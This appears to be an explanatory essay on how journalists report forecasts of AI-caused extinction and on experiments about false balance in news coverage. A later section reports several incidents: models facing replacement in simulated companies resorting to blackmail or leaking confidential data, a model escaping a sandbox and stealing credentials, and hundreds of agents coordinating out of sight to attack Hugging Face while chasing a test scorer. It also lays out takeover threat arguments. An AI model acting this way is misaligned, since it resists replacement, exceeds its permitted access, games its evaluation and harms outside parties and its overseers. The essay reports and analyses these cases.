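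By early December the institute had corrected the sentence in its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose rapid progress as the best match. The institute defended the question's design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It added that its main findings also rested on other evidence. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked the experts for their own probability, which seems the better design. A correction can't reach everyone who read the original. Aigazine, for example, told readers that experts were "putting 23% odds" on rapid progress.

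The error matters for risk forecasts because the institute's experts later gave separate chances of catastrophe for slow and for rapid progress. To combine these into one overall forecast, a reader needs the probability of each scenario, which the uncorrected sentence seemed to give.

The critic had also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, and that offering it as the minimum might push answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought it had already come true. To show how much the form of a question can matter, the critic cited a 2023 survey by the same institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The report's author called this a problem of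 measuring very small probabilities, separate from wording, but either problem makes such a number difficult for a reporter to quote.

### Missing dates, conditions and outcomes

Dates and conditions are easy to drop because a sentence reads well without them. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) presents two researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50% and gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A reporter who left out that condition would make Williams seem more pessimistic than Irving, which he may not be. If Williams also thinks there is an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall forecast is 14%.

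Advocates sometimes report forecasts carefully even when a more frightening statistic would help their case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build superintelligence. It reports that 38% of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, although it could have quoted 51% from the same survey. It mentions human extinction only as an example, in brackets, and adds that the question assumed AI able to outperform humans at all tasks.

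A retelling can also leave out part of the outcome that experts were asked about. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligent AI with current methods would be catastrophic. On *The Impact*, a programme on the American public-affairs channel TVW, he cited AI Impacts' survey of researchers and described the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the researchers' estimate also covered severe disempowerment. AI Impacts didn't ask about the two outcomes separately, so the probability of extinction alone is unknown. Scher also added a condition, "if we keep building it", that was not in the question.

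TVW's written account pairs Scher's remark with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that fears of an AI takeover are overblown. This gives the audience a second opinion about AI but doesn't correct the statistic. A producer who had checked the survey's wording could have done that in one sentence.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows the post with 24.1 million views.

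His former colleague Evan Hubinger replied in posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that the risk from present models is low and that he worries instead about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

Hubinger spoke for a group only when he wrote that AI could kill everyone, a claim consistent with any probability above zero. The estimate of more than 10% was his own. The two men also used different periods, with Coxon's decade ending around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036.

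Other outlets then passed these statements on, including the Indian newspaper Financial Express, the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*) and the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*). On 17 September, Scripps News carried a CNN wire story by Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

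| Version | Whose view | Period | Risk from present models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's posts | His own | Next decade | Low |
| Financial Express | His own, and not Anthropic's | Next decade | Low |
| Los Angeles Times, article | Hubinger's | Next decade | Not mentioned |
| Los Angeles Times, summary above the article | "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" | This decade | Not mentioned |
| Brown, opening (no probability) | "People in the artificial intelligence industry" | Within the decade | Not mentioned |
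| Brown, later in the story | Hubinger's | Ten years | Not mentioned |
| TRT Haber, headline | Nobody's | None | Not mentioned |

The Los Angeles Times reported Hubinger's forecast correctly in the article but not in the summary, which is the part that hurried readers see. The summary attributed his estimate to several researchers and replaced his deadline with Coxon's earlier one. A 10% risk by about 2030 means two to three times as much danger per year as a 10% risk by 2036. TRT Haber made the opposite mistake and attached Hubinger's ten-year period to Coxon's warning. Its headline, which in English is roughly "Probability that AI 'could kill all humans' is over 10 percent", presents a personal estimate as a measured fact, although the text beneath names Hubinger and gives the period.

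Adding "could" to a forecast also changes its meaning. TRT Haber, the Los Angeles Times and Financial Express all wrote of a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone. Read literally, this is the probability that AI will become capable of killing everyone, which may be much higher than the probability that it will do so. Hubinger used "could" when he described what he and his colleagues believe, and gave his number separately.

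His remark about present models was the qualification that reporters dropped most easily. In a short online post early on 9 September, Ali (2026) kept "personally" and the ten years but left out the remark. He may not have been able to include it, because Hubinger made it later, according to Financial Express. Brown wrote more than a week after Ali and could have included it. Without the remark, readers may think Hubinger fears the chatbots they already use. But reporters shouldn't use it to soften his forecast, because the forecast is about systems that don't exist yet.

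Some headlines left out the number. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the claim to the researcher and gave no probability. Zeteo's headline had nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", a vague phrase that replaced the various deadlines. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano's phrase describes an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction.

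The outlets also differed in whom they quoted in reply. Financial Express, which attributed the estimate most carefully, quoted no outside critic and instead said itself that there is no hard data behind the claims. The Los Angeles Times described the optimists' arguments fairly without naming any optimists, but it named and quoted David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risks and wants to stop AI now. Brown did the most to find opponents. The computer scientist Eric Xing argued that making and spreading a deadly virus is far harder than designing one. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that nobody can test the prediction. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought that few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Brown contrasted their views with those of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Thomas Larsen, who forecasts AI development.

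None of Brown's three critics gave a probability of their own. Someone who thinks a claim is untestable has no reason to put a number on it, so the only number in the story was Hubinger's, from the worried side, and it is the only one readers can remember.

Within days, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same interview he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", a doubt that readers miss if a reporter quotes only the 10%. Hinton was commenting on a number already in circulation, so a presenter who lists him and Hubinger as two experts who each arrived at 10% is counting one estimate twice.

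### What a report of a forecast must state

Anyone reporting a risk forecast should state at least who made it, what outcome they meant, by when, and under what condition. If the forecaster gave no date or condition, the reporter should say so. The reporter should also label an individual's estimate as personal, unless that person speaks for an organisation. For a survey, the reporter should add the number of respondents, the response rate, the spread of answers, and whether the figure is a median, a mean or the share of answers above a threshold.

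A news article can report a forecast and its context in a few sentences. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* used three for AI Impacts' 2024 survey, giving the mean, the median, both parts of the outcome (extinction or severe disempowerment), the number of answers and the response rate. It left out the spread of the answers and the fact that the question set no deadline. A version with both might read: "About one in ten of the AI researchers invited to a survey in December 2024 replied. Their median estimate of the chance that AI ever causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10%. A quarter of them answered 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more."

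A headline has less room, but the speaker, the outcome and the date usually fit. For example, "Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%" is four words shorter than Zeteo's headline.

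## Whether equal time for unequal evidence misleads audiences

Critics of false balance argue that when two opposed experts appear side by side, audiences conclude that expert opinion, or the evidence itself, is about evenly split. A weaker version of the claim is that audiences only underestimate how much the experts agree.

People's own views can also differ from what they think experts believe. A father may watch a television debate and conclude that doctors are divided about a vaccine, but still have his daughter vaccinated because he trusts the family doctor. Another may know that nearly all doctors recommend the vaccine and refuse it anyway. An experiment that measures only one of these beliefs can't show whether the other changed.

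### When readers already have the count

Readers who see one expert from each side may misjudge the field simply because they don't know how many experts each side has. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ruled out this explanation by telling every participant how many experts were on each side.

In his main experiment, 393 Americans recruited online each read one statement that a panel of leading economists had voted on. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and 93% of the economists agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Another was that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed. Of the other two statements, one also had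 strong agreement and one did not. All participants saw the percentages, and some, chosen at random, also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

Participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the probability that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement. The correct probability, calculated from the table, is about 87% for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% for the minimum wage.

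Koehler combined the three answers and found that people who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between statements on which the economists strongly agreed and those on which they did not. Nearly all of the difference came from the statements with strong agreement, where the comments made the economists look more divided. The effect was small, explaining 2.8% of the variation in answers that remained after accounting for the experiment's other factors (partial eta squared). Psychologists conventionally call 1% small and 6% medium.

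The effect on the prediction about 20 further economists, taken alone, was too weak to distinguish from chance. That question comes closest to asking people to repeat the percentage in the table, so the comments may have changed their impression of the panel more than their grasp of the number. But people who had read the comments were less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the high-agreement statements to guide government policy.

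Koehler had already found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. The critics had mostly praised five of the films and had mixed opinions of the other five. Some participants also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, and they distinguished less clearly between the two groups of films in their estimates.

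The groups differed by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. At 0.29, a random person who saw only the counts would separate the films more sharply than a random person from the other group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the excerpts had no effect. At 0.59, they would do so about 66 times in 100. The difference was largest in the experiment where participants had to score each excerpt, and so pay attention to it. Koehler suggests the effect may be stronger in ordinary journalism, where a lively quotation can attract more attention than a background sentence about what most experts think.

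The excerpts had a much larger effect when Koehler asked, at the end of the last film experiment, whether the critics had tended to agree with one another. The average rating was 2.5 among people who had read opposite excerpts, 3.6 among those who had seen only the counts, and 4.5 among those who had read two typical reviews of each film. Two similar quotations therefore pushed people towards false consensus by making the critics seem more united than the counts alone did.

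Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, used a similar design to study opinion about minimisation, a police tactic in which the interrogator plays down the seriousness of a crime. They told 254 participants that expert agreement about the tactic was either high or low, and gave some of them two opposing arguments to read. Reading the arguments lowered perceived agreement, especially among people told that it was high, and also reduced support for letting experts testify about the tactic. These results and Koehler's suggest that quoting one expert from each side does little extra harm when experts really are divided.

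### Why a comment can outweigh a table

The usual explanation is that a vivid argument from each side influences audiences more than a count of the experts who hold each view. Koehler's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (University of Waterloo, 2016) cites older research in which individual cases influenced people more than statistics did. In a 1980 experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard took him as typical of guards, even though they knew that the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Koehler suggests that readers may likewise struggle to discount a plausible argument when they know that few experts agree with it.

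One of his own comments shows how this could happen. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax wrote that climate change is such a large problem that no sufficient tax is feasible worldwide. This sounds reasonable, and a reader couldn't tell from it that only 2% of the panel took his side. A reader in a hurry could also easily miss that it doesn't answer the question, which was whether a tax would be cheaper than other policies.

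Other explanations fit the results too. Readers who see two opposed comments may picture two equal camps and move towards the midpoint between them. Or any conflict may make readers feel generally uncertain. Koehler designed his experiments to test whether the effect exists, and they don't show which explanation is right. The answer would matter to editors. If readers forget how unusual a dissenter is, explaining how the programme chose its guests should help. If they picture two equal camps, printing comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side may help more.

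Earlier experiments on news stories had given mixed results. Koehler describes a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which mentioning studies with contrary findings changed readers' sense of how certain the science was, while quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In another, by Jensen and Hurley in 2012, two conflicting articles made readers more uncertain about one issue and less uncertain about another. Hearing from opposed experts often leaves an audience with a less clear view of a field, but apparently not always.

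### Beliefs about experts and beliefs about the world

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims for it, only claims against it, or unrelated information. People who read both sides were more likely to believe that experts were divided, and were less certain themselves that vaccines do not cause autism. A statistical analysis suggested that their belief about experts accounted for their uncertainty. But the researchers did not change either belief separately to see whether the other followed, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption.

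The same researchers' *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a study of almost the same design with 320 undergraduates. Those who read the balanced article also said they were less likely to have their future children vaccinated. This result is more worrying, although it concerns what students expect to do years later rather than what parents actually did.

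A balanced article has had a clearer effect on what people think scientists believe about climate change. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, randomly divided 714 American adults into five groups of about 143. Four groups read a mock news article that presented the views of mainstream climate scientists, then those of scientists who rejected human-caused warming and offered other explanations. Before the article, one of these groups read a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, another read a warning about false balance, and a third read both. The warning described how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about scientific agreement.

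| Read beforehand | Read the balanced article | Estimated agreement among scientists | Estimated human contribution to climate trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 68.9% | 50.7% |
| Nothing | Yes | 63.5% | 47.0% |
| Warning | Yes | 70.0% | 53.2% |
| 97% statement | Yes | 86.1% | 53.4% |
| Both | Yes | 83.9% | 54.4% |

When shown without a warning or a statement, the article lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement by 5.4 percentage points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Estimates fell most among strong supporters of free markets. Readers still thought, on average, that nearly two-thirds of scientists agreed, so the stronger claim that audiences see an even split was false here. People who never saw the article already underestimated agreement by 28 points on average. One article can't explain much of that gap, though years of similar coverage might.

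The article had no statistically significant effect on readers' own belief in human-caused warming or their support for climate policy. Average belief and support both fell slightly, and a study with groups of this size could easily miss a small effect. Cook and colleagues mention a study by McCright and others in which balanced articles did lower people's own acceptance of climate change, most strongly among conservatives and not at all among liberals.

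An article may influence people less when they have already made up their minds. In the four groups that read the article, support for free markets explained about 32% of the variation in acceptance of human-caused warming, while the statement and the warning each explained less than 1%. People whose opinion on climate change follows from their politics may keep that opinion even after learning that scientists agree more, or less, than they had thought.

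In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) showed people a contrarian claim either alone or next to a climate scientist's view. The claim lowered perceived agreement in both cases, whatever the expertise of the person who made it. Much of the misleading effect may therefore come from hearing the dissenting view at all, even when nobody presents it as one half of a debate. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp adds that people who saw both sides seemed less likely to think climate change was worth worrying about. He suggests that some people prefer the more comforting view when they are given both.

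### Telling audiences where the weight lies

Statements that tell the audience where most experts stand, as in weight-of-evidence reporting, usually work. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, people who read the 97% statement before the article estimated that 86% of scientists agreed, well above the estimate even from people who never saw the article. Imundo and Rapp put their statement after the contrarian claim, and it removed the fall in perceived agreement. In some cases it also moved people closer to the scientists' view. In *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) found that describing how experts line up behind each claim reduced some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

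Koehler's participants had exact figures and still misjudged the panel, which seems to conflict with Cook and colleagues' results, but both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cook and colleagues compared people who read the 97% statement with people who didn't, and found that the statement helped a great deal. Koehler gave everyone the figures and found that adding opposing comments slightly reduced their benefit. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the statement without the article, so their experiment can't show whether the article also slightly reduced the statement's benefit.

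How the expert consensus is stated seems to matter. According to Koehler, an earlier experiment found that merely describing an expert as one of the few who disagree did not entirely undo the effect of balance. In another, numbers did more to protect readers' own beliefs about vaccines when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. This fits the idea that vividness is part of the problem. A statement of consensus may also fail if a dissenter attacks it directly. Cook and colleagues cite a study in which people read about the scientific consensus and then about a petition disputing it, and the petition cancelled the benefit.

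Despite the name, most weight-of-evidence statements in these experiments told people how many experts held a view, not how good the experts' reasons were. The difference hardly matters for vaccines and climate change, where experts agree because the evidence is strong.

### Adding guests, warning viewers and answering back

A broadcaster can also try to use its choice of guests to show which side most of the evidence supports. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three laboratory experiments with 887 German students. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

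The students read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it. They watched a mock television discussion in which a vaccine denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. In one version three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, and in another five advocates faced one denier. An advocate either answered the denier's claims or stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some students also read a short explanation of false balance before the discussion, without being told whether the programme had that fault.

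Before and after the discussion, all three experiments measured the students' own attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it. The last two also measured their confidence in the vaccine's safety and in the authorities. The discussion lowered all of these. The next table shows how much of the variation in those changes each remedy explained in the two larger experiments, again in partial eta squared.

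| Experiment and measure | More advocates than deniers | Warning beforehand | Advocate's rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, attitude | 0.1% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Second, intention | under 0.1% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Second, confidence | 0.4% | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| Third, attitude | 0.5% | 0.3% | 11.6% |
| Third, intention | 0.6% | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Third, confidence | 0.2% | 2.2% | 15.4% |

Outnumbering the deniers had no reliable effect on any measure. In the first experiment, it seemed that this might help if an advocate also answered the deniers, but that experiment had only 101 students, and the larger ones didn't confirm it. Most students had noticed the numbers, since about four in five could say exactly how many advocates had taken part.

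This doesn't show that airtime is irrelevant, because the experiments changed the number of guests but kept the amount of argument constant. In the first two, only one guest per side spoke, however many were present. In the third, everyone spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them. None of the experiments tested giving a dissenter one minute out of ten instead of five.

Schmid and colleagues considered whether the extra advocates failed to persuade people because they all worked for the same agency. They thought this unlikely because Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several sources relied on one original source as when the sources were independent. In that research, a four-to-one majority of statements also influenced people more than an even split did. Greater numbers can evidently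 persuade people in some settings, even if they didn't in a televised debate about a vaccine.

The warning slightly reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, all except the one for students' general attitude in the third experiment. The warning worked whether or not an advocate answered the denier, and whether or not the students cared much about the issue. A good rebuttal reduced the damage far more. Where the warning had a clear effect, the rebuttal explained two to seven times as much of the variation. But a broadcaster can't count on a good rebuttal, since a scientist may lack the training to answer or never get the chance. A warning takes little to produce, and the same text can be used in many programmes.

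These experiments measured students' own views of the vaccine, so they don't show whether the warning corrected beliefs about experts. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, which did measure those beliefs, a similar warning brought the estimate of scientific agreement back to 70%, about where it stood without the article, while the 97% statement raised it much further. The sample was chosen to resemble the American population in age, sex and income, so the benefit isn't limited to students. Neither remedy was reliably better at correcting estimates of agreement on one side of politics than on the other, though the 97% statement seems to have lowered trust in climate scientists among strong supporters of free markets.

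The warning also lowered trust in the contrarian scientists, which is a good outcome when their case is weak. But warning viewers about false balance before every debate may lead them to discount a dissenter with a strong case, and Schmid and colleagues did not test the warning on evenly matched opponents. A broadcaster should therefore have reason to think the sides are unequal before using the warning.

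### The BBC's change of practice

In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of the impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's science coverage. Grimes (2019) reports in *A dangerous balancing act* that the Trust criticised the BBC for giving "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change, and blamed an over-rigid use of the BBC's impartiality guidelines.

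The BBC then began training its reporters to recognise false balance. It also adopted a principle of due weight, under which a view's prominence should depend on its standing and including a wide range of views is not enough. When the Trust revisited the subject in 2014, it found that the criticism "still resonates today". It asked journalists to try to establish where scientific agreement lies and to "make that clear to audiences" (quoted in Koehler).

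The experiments support the second of these two instructions better. A clear statement of expert agreement helped in most tests, but none of the studies described here varied how long a dissenter spoke. Koehler's result also suggests that a BBC report with a good statement and two opposed guests would still leave viewers slightly unclear about what experts think. Neither he nor Grimes gives figures on whether BBC audiences became better informed after the change, so its success is hard to judge.

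Giving each side due weight also requires reporters who know the subject. Grimes writes that at the height of the MMR scare, journalists who didn't specialise in science wrote more than 80% of British stories about the vaccine. They often couldn't judge the evidence, so they defaulted to giving both sides equal coverage. A rule about prominence would not have helped them decide which side deserved more.

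### How far the results reach

Koehler, Cook and colleagues, and Schmid and colleagues all measured people's beliefs in the same session as the reading or viewing, so their studies provide little evidence about beliefs even a week later. A small effect might fade, or it might grow as people repeatedly encounter the same two sides. Rapp's explanation suggests it would grow, because people tend to believe claims they can easily recall, and repetition makes claims easier to recall. The remedies could fade too, and Schmid and colleagues call for tests of how long a warning remains effective.

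Koehler thinks a video of two experts arguing could mislead people more than the short written comments he used. But he chose topics on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions, and someone with firm views may dismiss the expert on the other side.

Grimes gives examples of much larger changes outside the laboratory. In Denmark, he writes, national media gave equal coverage to claims against the vaccine for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, and uptake fell from 79% to below 17% within a year. If balance alone caused this, the experiments greatly understate its effect. But frightening stories about a vaccine can deter parents even when nobody presents them as one side of a debate. Separating the two causes would require comparing Denmark with a similar country whose media reported the same fears in a different format.

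The main uncertainty is whether AI risks resemble the topics in these experiments. On those topics, the researchers knew how much the experts agreed, so they could tell when participants misjudged it.

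## Whether AI risk is a case of unequal evidence

In September 2026, Zeteo published two opposing essays on successive days. Nate Soares argued that the threat of human extinction is real and that people must heed the warning signs immediately. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, told readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution. Critics would call such a pairing false balance if the subject were vaccines and autism.

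In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, the philosopher Giulia Terzian describes false balance as improperly portraying a conflict of views as a dispute between epistemic equals (people equally well placed to know). Some disputes are between equals, so a critic of the pairing has to show that one side has much better support and that a presenter can find this out without taking either side's word for it. An editor who dropped Marx because Soares thinks the sceptics are wrong, for example, would be taking Soares's side.

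The dispute about vaccines and autism meets both conditions. Studies comparing large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children have found no difference in autism rates, and a reporter can check the counts without first choosing which doctor to believe. Breast cancer screening is a harder case. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* gives it as an example of a topic where the evidence may conflict and people may disagree about what to do, and advises reporters to consider both.

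The philosopher Mikkel Gerken sees a tension between two ideals of journalism: presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony. A reporter who can't tell whose testimony is more reliable can follow only the first.

### The claims inside "AI could cause extinction"

The claim that AI could cause human extinction rests on several other claims, each with a different kind of evidence. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that evidence that a system could contribute to a major cyberattack can't by itself establish the probability of extinction, and that giving a date for extinction is a further claim.

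| Claim | Main support | Is it false balance to give equal room to someone who denies it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes act against their operators' instructions or wishes | Documented incidents and experiments | Yes |
| AI capabilities are rising fast | Measurements | Yes, for the kinds of task that researchers measure |
| Future systems could escape human control for good | Argument, with some support from experiments | No |
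| Such an escape would kill everyone | Argument | No |
| It will happen by a given date | Personal judgement, partly informed by trends | No |

Researchers have often provoked AI systems into bad behaviour. Davila Montenegro describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some used blackmail or disclosed confidential information. In a more recent experiment, according to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*, a model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its task. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how common it is, partly because Anthropic's scenarios deliberately left the models few harmless options.

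The research organisation METR measures an AI system's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. Most of the tasks involve software, as Davila Montenegro notes, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can do any kind of work unsupervised for 16 hours.

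No AI system has yet taken lasting control away from people, so the claim that a future one could do so depends on argument. Soares told Brown that escaped AIs would pursue almost any goal more effectively with more computers. If they had no reason to keep the world habitable for humans, he thinks, they would by default transform it into one where humans can't survive. According to Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, thinks the horror stories people make up about AI have no connection with what the technology can do or where it is heading. His dismissal seems too sweeping, since models in tests have already pursued goals at people's expense, though nobody has tested a system that its operators couldn't stop.

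There is even less evidence that an escape would be fatal. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests treating risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and vulnerability of what is exposed to it. In an extinction forecast everyone is exposed, so the dispute is about how vulnerable humanity would be and about the hazard, which Benthall complains people describe only as "AI".

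Critics think humanity is well protected against the obvious routes. Heidy Khlaaf told Brown that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Gulf News reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if AI becomes part of the chain of decisions or gains unauthorised access. Soares answers that the AI he fears wouldn't need existing weapons, because it could develop its own from almost nothing.

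His answer could be given to any obstacle a critic names, so the claim is very hard to test, though it may still be true. A chess beginner can be sure that a grandmaster will beat her without knowing which moves he will play. But she is sure because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times, whereas superintelligence has no track record.

People can draw opposite conclusions even from the same example. In 1995 the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with the nerve gas sarin. Grace Huckins asks what the cult would have done with a tool that could produce a pathogen deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles. A journalist in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* instead recalls that the cult also tried anthrax and botulism and failed, and argues that practical difficulties have done more to prevent such attacks than the difficulty of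 inventing viruses. The two disagree about whether AI will remove the main obstacle to such attacks, which can't be determined from the cult's history.

A forecast of AI catastrophe by a given date requires a judgement about each of several steps, and moderate differences at each step can multiply into an enormous difference in the overall forecast. Suppose two forecasters consider whether companies will build superintelligence this century, whether it will escape control if they do, and whether everyone will die if it escapes. One gives each step a probability of 58% and the other gives each 11%. Their overall forecasts are about 20% and 0.13%, close to the final medians of the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration. With so little evidence about any of the steps, neither forecaster's guesses are absurd.

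Calculations of this kind can also give a false impression of precision. Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. He preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, because averages mislead when the inputs range over several orders of magnitude.

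A sceptic could argue that his side has much better evidence, since AI has never come close to killing everyone. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from the number of deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would be based on present technology and not the future systems that people fear. Worried researchers instead start by comparing humans to species that met a more capable one. A presenter can't choose between these two starting points without taking a side in the dispute.

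An editor can therefore reasonably give Soares and Marx equal room when the question is whether AI will wipe out humanity. The editor would create false balance by also giving equal room to a guest who denied that AI agents have ever attacked anyone's systems, or to one who claimed that experiments have proved extinction likely.

### What the Hugging Face attack shows

The best-documented incident of 2026 is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Big Technology, hundreds of agents exploited the company's security gaps in pursuit of a testing goal during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack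 began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate to harm a real company that nobody told them to attack, and that their operators may take days to notice. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computer systems but killed nobody, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is a far more limited goal than taking over the world.

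The journalist in Formosa Deportiva's article says the agents were following instructions to pass a test and cautions against attributing intentions to them. Huckins sees the same fact as a reason for concern. She explains that in the most common extinction scenario, an AI wipes out humans because they are in the way of a goal they gave it, not because it hates them, much as the agents endangered another site's infrastructure to get a good result. Both descriptions are accurate, because people gave the agents their goal but didn't want them to pursue it that way.

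How much such an incident should change a forecast depends on how likely it was even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Suppose an observer thinks there was a 90% chance of an attack like this by now if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it won't, because companies also have accidents with technologies they later master. The attack is then 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so it should raise a forecast of 2% to about 3%, and one of 20% to about 27%. Two people who agree on everything that happened can therefore both become more worried and still disagree almost as much as before.

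### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some critics object to any numerical estimate of the risk, high or low. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

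A forecaster could estimate AI risk by counting similar past events, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none is similar enough. She could also use a reliable theory, as is possible for asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can infer how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Without similar events or a theory, the forecaster can only offer her own judgement and ask people to trust it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' judgements ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

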